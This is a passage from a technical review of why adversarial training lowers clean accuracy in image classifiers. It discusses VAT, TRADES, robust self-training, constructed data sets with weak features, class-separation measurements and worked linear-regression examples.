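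VAT's gains were much larger, but it started with only a few thousand labels, while here every CIFAR-10 training image was labeled. Ordinary accuracy also had less room to improve. Standard training on the same 500,000 images, with labels guessed by an earlier network, raised it only from 96.0% to 96.4%.

The entropy penalty lowered VAT's test error on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, but in robust training a weight of 3 left the network with only 19.1% clean accuracy, when random guessing would give 10%. This is probably because a network can satisfy both penalties by giving the same confident answer to every unlabelled image. The strong attack makes the smoothness penalty hard to satisfy in any other way. Carmon and colleagues suggest that a robust network also never becomes accurate enough for its own predictions to be good virtual labels. When they instead labelled the extra images once, with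 an accurate network from standard training, and kept those labels (robust self-training), clean accuracy rose to 89.7% and robust accuracy to 62.5%.

They also tested one of the remaining differences between VAT and TRADES. Holding the clean prediction fixed during the update, as VAT does, did not change the smaller network's final performance, so this difference is unlikely to explain why VAT keeps its clean accuracy.

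Carmon and colleagues also tried random noise in place of the attack. They trained one ResNet-110 on noisy images with their true labels and another with a smoothness penalty between clean and noisy images. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by roughly three points but raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 by 13 points. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a calculation guarantees, with high confidence, a correct answer under every perturbation up to that length.

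Here the label-free method had the lower clean accuracy. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, so its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image was about 14, far above the budgets used for attacks. A random search can evidently lower clean accuracy too if the perturbations are large and the penalty has a high weight. These networks also classify each image by a vote over many noisy copies of it, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with the others in this section.

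### How robust VAT networks are

If VAT keeps its clean accuracy because its search is weak, VAT networks should have little resistance to a strong attack. Miyato and colleagues did not test this, since they attacked their networks only with VAT's own one-step search. AutoAttack results for the original method are hard to find, but it has been tested with PGD.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, trained networks with a label-free penalty and varied the number of steps used to search for each perturbation. With one step, which they describe as the original VAT algorithm, the networks had relatively high clean accuracy but close to zero accuracy under seven-step PGD. More steps made the networks more robust. This is the most direct evidence that the strength of the search separates VAT from TRADES, because the penalty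 leaves out the label however many steps are used.

VAT did much better in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), which compared it with new methods for using unlabelled images in robust training. The experiment used 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN. The weakest new method was more accurate than VAT under attack by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on SVHN. It beat training without unlabelled images by 12.9 and 16.9 points, so VAT beat that baseline by about 6.5 and 15.3 points. A network with no robustness could hardly have scored this well, and this version of VAT probably used a stronger search than the original.

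Weak searches can also leave clean accuracy high in adversarial training with labels. For example, the one-step network described earlier kept 84.89% clean accuracy but had no robustness. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting.

Teymourian and colleagues examined a network that had failed in this way after training at 8/255. Its accuracy under the one-step attack dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had become robust to perturbations close to the training size but not to some smaller ones. The researchers attribute the failure to perturbations that vary too little in size and direction, and varying the step size during training prevented it.

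VAT networks may have similar gaps, which would fit Suzuki and Sato's explanation for why increasing ε gradually helps. However, VAT's search starts in a random direction, which adds some variety, and follows the KL divergence instead of the label loss. The near-zero accuracy under PGD is consistent with such gaps, but also with a penalty that never made the network smooth enough at any distance.

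### Labels that no longer fit and margins that are too wide

Some explanations for the loss of clean accuracy concern the training target for perturbed images. Dong and colleagues, who study label noise in adversarial training, and Pang and colleagues (2022) object that the label stays fixed while the image changes. If a perturbation makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, the original label is no longer quite right.

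To illustrate the objection, suppose the logistic unit's probabilities are exactly correct, so that 90% of inputs with a certain score belong to the first class. Among inputs with a score 1 lower, 77% do. When an attack lowers the score by 1, adversarial training keeps the original labels, 90% of which are for the first class, and so pushes the prediction at the perturbed input towards 90% rather than 77%.

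Replacing the true label with a virtual label does not solve this problem. The virtual label is the prediction at the original input, 90%, and the KL penalty is 0.059 even though both of the unit's predictions are perfect. The objection therefore applies to TRADES and VAT as well as adversarial training, and it becomes more serious as the budget grows. It is less clear how much this matters on CIFAR-10. People can still recognise nearly all images after a change of 8/255, so badly wrong labels should be rare, and most of the effect would have to come from images that were already ambiguous.

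Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) raise a different concern, that adversarial training creates excessive margins. The margin is the distance from an image to the decision boundary, and moving the boundary farther from one image than robustness requires can put other images on the wrong side. Wang and colleagues list Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method, HAT, at 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, PGD training had 56.56% and 25.02%. If the two sets of results are comparable, HAT gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.3 points of robust accuracy, so probably only some of the margin was unnecessary.

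Researchers disagree about how to treat images close to the boundary. The GAIRAT method gives them more weight, and the MMA method gives them smaller perturbations. In the same CIFAR-100 comparison, both had higher clean accuracy than PGD training (58.43% for GAIRAT and 60.60% for MMA) but much lower robust accuracy (17.54% and 18.40%). Whether a test reveals this drop in robust accuracy can depend on the attack. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), almost all the methods that treat some images as more important than others did better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but worse under the strongest attack in AutoAttack.

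Wang and colleagues propose that the problem comes from how the network represents perturbed images. They argue that full-strength perturbations of borderline images give the network no consistent pattern to learn and fragment its decision boundary. They want the internal representation to change steadily as the perturbation grows, as long as the predicted class stays the same. TRADES instead penalises any change in the predicted probabilities, even one that doesn't change the predicted class.

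This idea improves accuracy only slightly on larger networks. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 87.49% under PGD training to 87.54%, and robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%. Adding it to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, on a network similar to ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the WideResNet reached 49.32% clean accuracy with this idea, better than with PGD training but below TRADES's 51.14%.

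## A constructed data set on which no accurate classifier is robust

Adversarial training might lower clean accuracy because it is a poor way to train, or because the data do not allow any classifier to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem where the second explanation holds. Even unlimited data and a perfect training method would not remove the trade-off in this problem.

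### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first number alone predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, while any one of the others does so only 51.2% of the time.

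Together, however, the weak features predict y better than the first feature does. Their average has a mean of 0.03y, and averaging 10,000 independent numbers shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is therefore wrong only when the average falls more than three standard deviations short of its mean, which gives it a clean accuracy of 99.87%.

An attack that can change every number by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y instead of 0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. Each change is tiny compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but all 10,000 changes push the average the same way. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

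### The theorem and its proof

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this weakness is not specific to averaging. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

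The proof uses the attack described above, which leaves the first feature unchanged and gives the weak features the distribution they have in the other class. The table shows how often the first feature and the weak features as a group indicate the same class.

| | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 95%, and that class is correct | 5%, and the other class is correct |
| Different classes | 5%, and the weak features are right | 95%, and the first feature is right |

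A classifier cannot distinguish a clean input from an attacked one in the same row. If it uses the first feature to classify a share q of the inputs in the bottom row, it gets 0.05q of the clean inputs wrong and 0.95q of the attacked inputs right, so it gains 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Giving the opposite answer in the top row also raises robust accuracy, but only by 1/19 of a point for each point of clean accuracy lost. The best possible rate is therefore 19 to 1, which is the theorem's limit.

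### Why adversarial training drops the weak features

An ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A weight v on a weak feature adds 0.03v to that score on average, but with ε = 0.06 the attack removes 0.06v. Under the worst-case attack, the weight therefore lowers the score by 0.03v on average, and it also adds noise. A weight u on the first feature adds 0.9u on average, and the attack removes only 0.06u.

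Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, sets every weak weight to zero. The resulting classifier has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, provided that η is at least 4/√d, which is slightly more than the 0.03 used here. Adversarial training works as intended in this problem, where robustness requires losing some accuracy. The size of the drop in accuracy means little, because they chose p = 0.95 only for illustration.

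They also looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers that distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with only a faint correlation with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

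### The same data with an ℓ2 budget

The theorem concerns ℓ∞ budgets, and Tsipras and colleagues do not work out the effect of an ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 shifts the average of the weak features the most when it changes each of them by 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean of the average then falls from 0.03 to 0.02, still two standard deviations from zero, so accuracy under attack is 97.7%. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 lowers accuracy far more because it allows an ℓ2 length of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6.

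The same approach gives the size of a VAT-like KL penalty. Suppose each classifier's probabilities are exactly correct given the features it uses. The table compares the averaging classifier with one that uses only the first feature.

| | Average of weak features | First feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.87% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2 just under 1 | 97.7% | 95% |
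| KL penalty, ℓ∞ 0.06 | about 18 | 0.0008 |
| KL penalty, ℓ2 1 | about 0.05 | 0.49 |

With the ℓ∞ budget, the penalty strongly pushes the classifier to drop the weak features, even though the penalty does not use the label. This agrees with the TRADES experiments, where removing the label did not prevent the loss of accuracy. With the ℓ2 budget, the penalty is about ten times larger for the first feature than for the weak ones, so it does little to push the classifier to drop the weak features. A perturbation of length just over 1 can reverse the sign of the first feature on every input.

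The choice of norm cannot account for the whole difference between adversarial training and VAT. Longer ℓ2 perturbations would also reduce the averaging classifier's accuracy, to 50% at length 3 and 0.13% at length 6. VAT's perturbations are not always short, and adversarial training on photographs lowers clean accuracy with ℓ2 budgets too.

### Alternating stripes

Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler example in the TRADES paper. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and stripes of width ε alternate between two classes. With ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 belong to the negative class, numbers from 0.1 to 0.2 to the positive class, and so on.

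The best classifier for clean inputs labels every stripe correctly. But a change of ε can move any number into a neighbouring stripe, so this classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The classifier that minimises the TRADES objective approaches the first one as the weight on the penalty goes to zero, and the constant one as the weight grows.

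Both examples assume that an input keeps its original label after the attack. This is easiest to see with the stripes, where a number that moves into the next stripe would normally belong to the other class. The same is true of the data set with 10,000 weak features. Suppose an attack leaves the first feature at +1 and moves the average of the weak features to −0.03. Among unattacked inputs with these values, the odds are more than three million to one that the label is −1. The averaging classifier gives this most probable answer and is counted wrong only because the input started in the other class. The examples therefore apply to photographs only if photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people would ignore.

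### Non-robust features in photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs do contain such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attack makes y × f(x) as small as it can on each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the constructed data, the attack lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.84 for the first feature and from 0.03 to −0.03 for each weak feature.

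Nobody can list the features in photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training images. In one experiment, they used a standard network to perturb each CIFAR-10 image slightly until the network assigned it to another class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on it still had good accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in unaltered photographs.

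In one version, the new class was chosen at random, so an image's visible content carried almost no information about its label. In another, each class was always replaced with the same other class. Visible content then consistently predicted the wrong label, but the network still learned enough from the faint patterns to do well on the test set.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from unrelated images and altered them until an adversarially trained network represented them in nearly the same way as the original training images. Standard training on the altered images produced a network with good accuracy on ordinary images and considerable robustness. When they made the images with a standard network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The difference must come from the images, because the training method was the same.

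If non-robust features help classify unaltered photographs, stopping a network from using them should lower clean accuracy. The experiments support this explanation but do not measure how much of the loss it accounts for. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights. Removing a blind spot need not lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that truly useful features should be enough to learn good general representations of images.

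Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition inside the network causes adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attack can activate many overlapping features together.

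Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence for ImageNet networks was only indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders described robust networks more accurately. Images altered by PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as clean images did.

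On this account, a robust network loses accuracy because it has room for fewer features. A larger network should therefore lose less, whereas on the constructed data no network can avoid the trade-off, whatever its size. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they do not know how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes.

### How far apart the classes are

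In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) give the strongest argument that photographs differ from the constructed data. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad categories.

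| Data set | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

For SVHN they left out three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also had a few duplicates and noisy images.

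Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues proved that when whole classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and, if the measured distance holds for the whole class, at least 0.212 from any other. After a change of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still assigns it to its own class. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification.

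The theorem requires the distance between entire classes, but Yang and colleagues could measure only the distance between the images in the data sets. In high dimensions, a wide gap between sampled points is weak evidence about the classes they come from. Yang and colleagues point out that the bell curves in the constructed data overlap, so its classes are not separated. But a sample from those curves would easily pass their test, even though no accurate classifier is robust on this data. If we drew 50,000 inputs, every pair from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, which is 25 times the required distance of 0.12.

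Yang and colleagues also found that adversarial training fits its training images well. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, compared with 83.51% of clean test images and 43.51% of attacked ones. The loss of clean accuracy therefore occurs almost entirely on new images. The same pattern would appear in the constructed data, where a flexible enough classifier could memorise a sample robustly, but the theorem would still apply to it on new inputs.

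Their experiments with dropout are better evidence that some of the loss is avoidable. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with a penalty weight of 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy, so about half of the gap in clean accuracy between TRADES and standard training remained.

A robust and accurate classifier can also exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one requires more data. A shortage of data can therefore cause a loss even when the classes do not overlap.

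### Perturbations that change the true class

The distance between existing images also doesn't measure how people would label the perturbed images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that make people see one MNIST digit as another. Their program took a test digit, found the closest training image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit on the size of the change allowed. They also made some changes by hand. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

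| ℓ∞ budget | Successful changes, automatic | Successful changes, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Research on MNIST often uses a budget of 0.3, less than half of the 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured between classes. According to the separation test, a perfectly robust classifier is therefore possible at this budget, but people often see a different digit after a permitted change. The distances between images in the data set do not show this, because none of those images looks like the altered digits.

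A network whose answer stays the same for all changes within such a budget must disagree with people on some images. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the digits that the program had altered and 12% of those that people had altered. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these changes than undefended networks.

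Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself, so looking for a better measure of distance does not easily solve the problem.

Changes in the true class are unlikely to explain much of the accuracy lost on photographs at the usual perturbation budgets. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19, while an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1 on an image of the usual size. They expect changes in the true class to become a problem for photographs once networks are robust to much larger perturbations.

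### Two theorems from October 2026

Recent theory gives conditions under which robustness reduces accuracy only slightly or not at all. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the decision boundaries of the most robust and the most accurate classifiers in two-class problems. They proved that the distance between the boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The result holds for classifiers of any shape and perturbation budgets in any norm.

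The main assumptions are that inputs can occur everywhere in the space, and that one class becomes steadily more probable than the other as an input moves away from the boundary. The bound applies within a limited region, and its constant depends on the data and the number of dimensions. A small shift in the boundary lowers clean accuracy only slightly, because the two classes are almost equally probable near it and either answer is often wrong.

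The earlier theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, and only its companion result on training is restricted to linear ones. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as a result about linear classifiers and attribute the trade-off to classifiers that are too simple, but the two theorems are compatible for other reasons. The first feature in the constructed data takes only two values, which the new theorem does not allow. The new bound also matters mainly when ε is small for the data, whereas the constructed trade-off needs a budget of 2η. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier would keep 97.7% robust accuracy.

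With a finite sample, the result of Morris and colleagues requires at least on the order of 1/ε^(1.5d) training inputs, where d is the number of input dimensions. Taken literally for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. The theorem describes what would be possible with unlimited data and has little bearing on training with 50,000 images.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) identifies a family of problems where the accuracy loss persists even with unlimited data. The networks are simplified transformers that learn each new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their parameters. Each task has two classes that follow bell curves with opposite means and the same spread, and the tasks differ by a random rotation. The result requires a network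 with enough layers and an attack whose ℓ2 budget is smaller than the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes.

Whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy depends on the variances of the data. The most accurate classifier gives each independent direction the weight

mean / variance

and the most robust classifier gives it

mean / (variance + τ)

where τ is a positive number that grows with the budget. If every direction that separates the classes has the same variance, adding τ only rescales the weights and no answer changes. If the variances differ, the weights shift away from the low-variance directions, and Kumano proved that clean accuracy then falls by a fixed amount.

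The effect appears in an example with two directions, one with mean 2 and variance 1, and the other with mean 0.4 and variance 0.04. The two are equally informative, since each mean is two standard deviations from zero. The most accurate classifier uses weights of 2 and 10 and has 99.8% clean accuracy. For an ℓ2 budget of 1.07, τ is 1 and the robust weights are 1 and 0.38. These weights lower clean accuracy to 98.4% but raise robust accuracy from 15% to 84%. The second direction corresponds to the weak features, as it is informative but easy for an attack to reverse.

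Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on pairs of image classes and tested them on classes not used in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, another photograph data set, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs.

The theorem may also help explain VAT's results for CIFAR-10, because Miyato and colleagues whitened those images, giving them the same overall variance in every direction. In Kumano's setting, the direction that separates the classes then has a single variance, so even adversarial training with true labels would not lower clean accuracy at an ℓ2 budget within the theorem's limit. Real photographs do not follow two bell curves, however. VAT also did well on SVHN images that Oliver and colleagues had not whitened,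 so whitening can be at most part of the explanation.

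## A regression problem where limited data cause the loss, and how unlabelled data repair it

On the data set with 10,000 weak features, no classifier is both accurate and robust, so more training data cannot produce one. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a problem where one predictor makes no errors on clean or perturbed inputs, and every perturbed training point has its correct label. Fitting those points can still raise the error on clean inputs, because the training set is too small to determine the right predictor.

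They consider this case closer to photographs because people hardly notice the usual perturbations, which makes human vision an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered that people score below neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the faint patterns that networks use. Neither argument settles the matter for photographs, but the regression problem shows that accuracy can fall even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

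### An extra training point that raises the error

The problem is linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Each input consists of three numbers, and its target is their weighted sum, with no noise. The true weights are 1, 0.1 and 1.1. Each of the three numbers averages zero across inputs, and they are uncorrelated. The first two have variances of 1 and 5.

The only training point is (0, 0, 1), with target 1.1. It determines the third weight but gives no information about the other two. Many predictors fit it, and the training method chooses the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which is (0, 0, 1.1). The test error is the mean squared difference from the correct target:

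1 × (error in the first weight)² + 5 × (error in the second weight)² = 1 × 1² + 5 × 0.1² = 1.05

Now add the point (1, 1, 0). Its correct target is also 1.1, so it can serve as a perturbed copy of the original point with the right label. To fit it, the first two weights must add up to 1.1, and the smallest such weights are 0.55 and 0.55. Both are now wrong by 0.45, and the test error is

1 × 0.45² + 5 × 0.45² = 1.215

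The extra point correctly showed that the two weights sum to 1.1. The preference for small weights then split this total equally, which made the second weight too large, and an error in that weight raises the test error five times as much as an equal error in the first. If both variances were 1, the same point would cut the test error from 1.01 to 0.405. With these true weights, the point raises the test error only if the second variance is more than about 4.1 times the first.

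The effect of the extra point also depends on the true weights. If the second weight were 0.5, the point would move both estimates from zero to 0.75, closer to their true values.

### Theorem 1 and its safe conditions

Raghunathan and colleagues derived a general formula for the effect of correctly labelled extra points. Take the part of the true weights that standard training misses, and split it into two perpendicular pieces. The extra points reveal the piece v, while the piece w stays unknown. With Σ for the matrix of the inputs' variances and covariances, Theorem 1 is

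test error without the extra points − test error with them = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The term vᵀΣv is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The other term can be negative, because the errors from missing v and missing w may partly cancel. In the example, standard training misses (1, 0.1), the sum of v = (0.55, 0.55) and w = (0.45, −0.45). The second components nearly cancel, leaving an error of only 0.1 in that direction. Learning v removes the 0.55 and leaves an error of −0.45. The formula gives 1.815 − 1.98 = −0.165, which matches the rise from 1.05 to 1.215.

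Each of these conditions guarantees that the extra points do no harm, whatever the true weights are:

- Every direction has the same variance, and the inputs are uncorrelated. The second term is then zero because v and w are perpendicular.
- The original and extra points together determine every weight, so w is zero.
- There is a single extra point, and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ. In the example, (1, 0, 0) would reduce the test error to 0.05, and (0, 1, 0) would reduce it to 1.

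Whitened data meet the equal-variance condition, and Miyato and colleagues whitened CIFAR-10 before applying VAT. A linear predictor on whitened pixels would therefore avoid this kind of harm, but a neural network computes its own features from the pixels, and those need not have equal variances.

The harm can also occur when training prefers the smallest sum of absolute weights instead of the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that all three true weights are 1, so the inputs (1.5, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1.5) and (1.5, 0, 1) all have the target 2.5. Training on (1.5, 1, 0) alone gives the weights (1.67, 0, 0), which are also right for (1.5, 0, 1) but predict 0 for (0, 1, 1.5). Adding (0, 1, 1.5) as a perturbed copy changes the weights to (0, 2.5, 0), which predict 0 for (1.5, 0, 1). Test error rises if (1.5, 0, 1) is more common than (0, 1, 1.5).

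### Fitting a staircase with a smooth curve

A staircase function shows the same effect visually. The input is a number and the target is that number rounded down, so 3 and 3.2 both have the target 3. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest are slightly above a whole number. The predictor is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Training selects the curve that bends least among those that fit the data.

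Standard training on a few whole numbers fits a straight line. The line is right at every whole number, including those without training data, and slightly wrong at the rare inputs in between. Adding perturbed copies of the training points forces the curve to level off around each one. If the last training point is 4 and the curve must be flat just above it, the curve that bends least stays at 4 for all larger inputs. At 9, that curve is off by 5, while the straight line is correct.

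Raghunathan and colleagues calculated how adding one training point changes the error on a ten-step staircase with training points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding another whole number made no difference, but adding a perturbed copy of 2, 3 or 4 raised the error sharply. They also constructed a family of staircases in which the ratio of the error with perturbed copies to the error without them grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

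Theorem 1 explains this through the eigenvectors of Σ, which for the staircase are waves along the input axis. The slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, so errors in them add the most to the test error. Fitting a perturbed copy corrects a fast, local wave but also alters the slow waves that set the overall slope.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, simulated a staircase with noisy targets. Adversarial training had a higher test error than standard training when samples were few. The difference shrank as the sample grew and eventually reversed, because adversarial training fitted the rare inputs between whole numbers before they appeared in the sample. Training on randomly perturbed copies also raised the error in small samples, so a weaker search for perturbations does not avoid the loss in this problem.

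They then replaced the staircase with a flat line, so that the robust predictor was also the simplest. Adversarial training now lowered the test error at every sample size, because requiring equal predictions at neighbouring inputs averaged out some of the noise in the targets. So smoothing can help or harm depending on how complicated the smooth solution is, even when all the perturbed labels are correct.

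### Robust self-training and why it removes the cost

Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues applied to photographs in 2019, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled images in the standard way.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images, and keep those labels fixed.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust method, such as TRADES.

Raghunathan and colleagues analysed an idealised version for regression. It selects the predictor that differs least from the standard predictor on unlabelled inputs, among those that fit the labelled data exactly and whose output never changes under an allowed perturbation.

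In the example, the first two weights, a and b, must still add up to 1.1. The standard predictor sets both to zero, so the mean squared difference from it on unlabelled inputs is a² + 5b². This is smallest at a = 0.917 and b = 0.183. Both weights are wrong by only 0.083, and the test error is 6 × 0.083², or about 0.042. The second number varies more than the first in the unlabelled inputs, so putting most of the total on the first weight keeps the predictions closer to the standard predictor's.

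Theorem 2 guarantees that this method never has a higher test error than the standard predictor. The proof comes down to Pythagoras' theorem. Let the squared distance between two predictors be the mean squared difference between their outputs over all inputs. A predictor's test error is then its squared distance from the true predictor. The predictors that meet the requirements form a flat set, in this case a line, which contains the true predictor. Robust self-training selects the point of that set nearest to the standard predictor, so the three predictors form a right-angled triangle:

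standard test error = squared distance from standard to self-trained predictor + self-trained test error

In the example, this is 1.05 = 1.008 + 0.042. The robust error equals the clean error because the allowed perturbations do not change the output.

The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs, targets without noise and a true predictor whose output never changes under perturbation. Its baseline is standard training on the labelled data alone, although standard training could use the unlabelled data too. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled images would remove the entire loss of accuracy for neural networks.

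### What VAT does with the same inputs

VAT uses unlabelled inputs only in its smoothness penalty. In the regression example, perfect smoothness would require the prediction to stay the same when the input changes by (1, 1, −1), the change that turns the training point into its perturbed copy. Together with the labelled point, this again makes the first two weights add up to 1.1. The preference for small weights still makes each 0.55, and the test error stays at 1.215 however many unlabelled inputs there are. Robust self-training does better because it also uses the standard predictor's outputs on those inputs.

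For photographs, an important difference is when each method sets its labels. A virtual label changes whenever the network does, while robust self-training takes fixed labels from a network that was not required to be smooth. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* compared changing and fixed labels under a multi-step attack. With many unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, fixed labels gave clearly higher robust accuracy, and on SVHN the two performed about equally well. Combining them worked best, reaching 54.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 true labels and 32,000 unlabelled images, compared with 55.5% when all the images had true labels.

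Later training cannot correct errors in fixed labels. In the same paper, standard training on labels from a weaker network lost about 0.8 points of clean accuracy for each additional point of label error. Robust accuracy was much less sensitive, falling by less than ten points even when half the labels were wrong. Fixed labels therefore suit data sets on which standard training is already accurate. VAT's largest gains came when labels were scarce and the first predictions were poor, which is when labels that can improve during training are most useful.

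Carmon and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why robustness can require more inputs but not more labels. In their model, two classes follow bell curves centred on μ and −μ in d dimensions. With n₀ labelled examples, a simple classifier has a clean error of at most one third. Robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of ε requires roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples, but the extra ones need no labels.

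The method labels each new input with the first classifier, reverses the sign of those labelled negative, and averages all the inputs. Wrong labels make the average shorter, but it still points close to the direction of μ, and its noise shrinks as inputs accumulate. If half the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant, belonging to neither class, the method needs about four times as many.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

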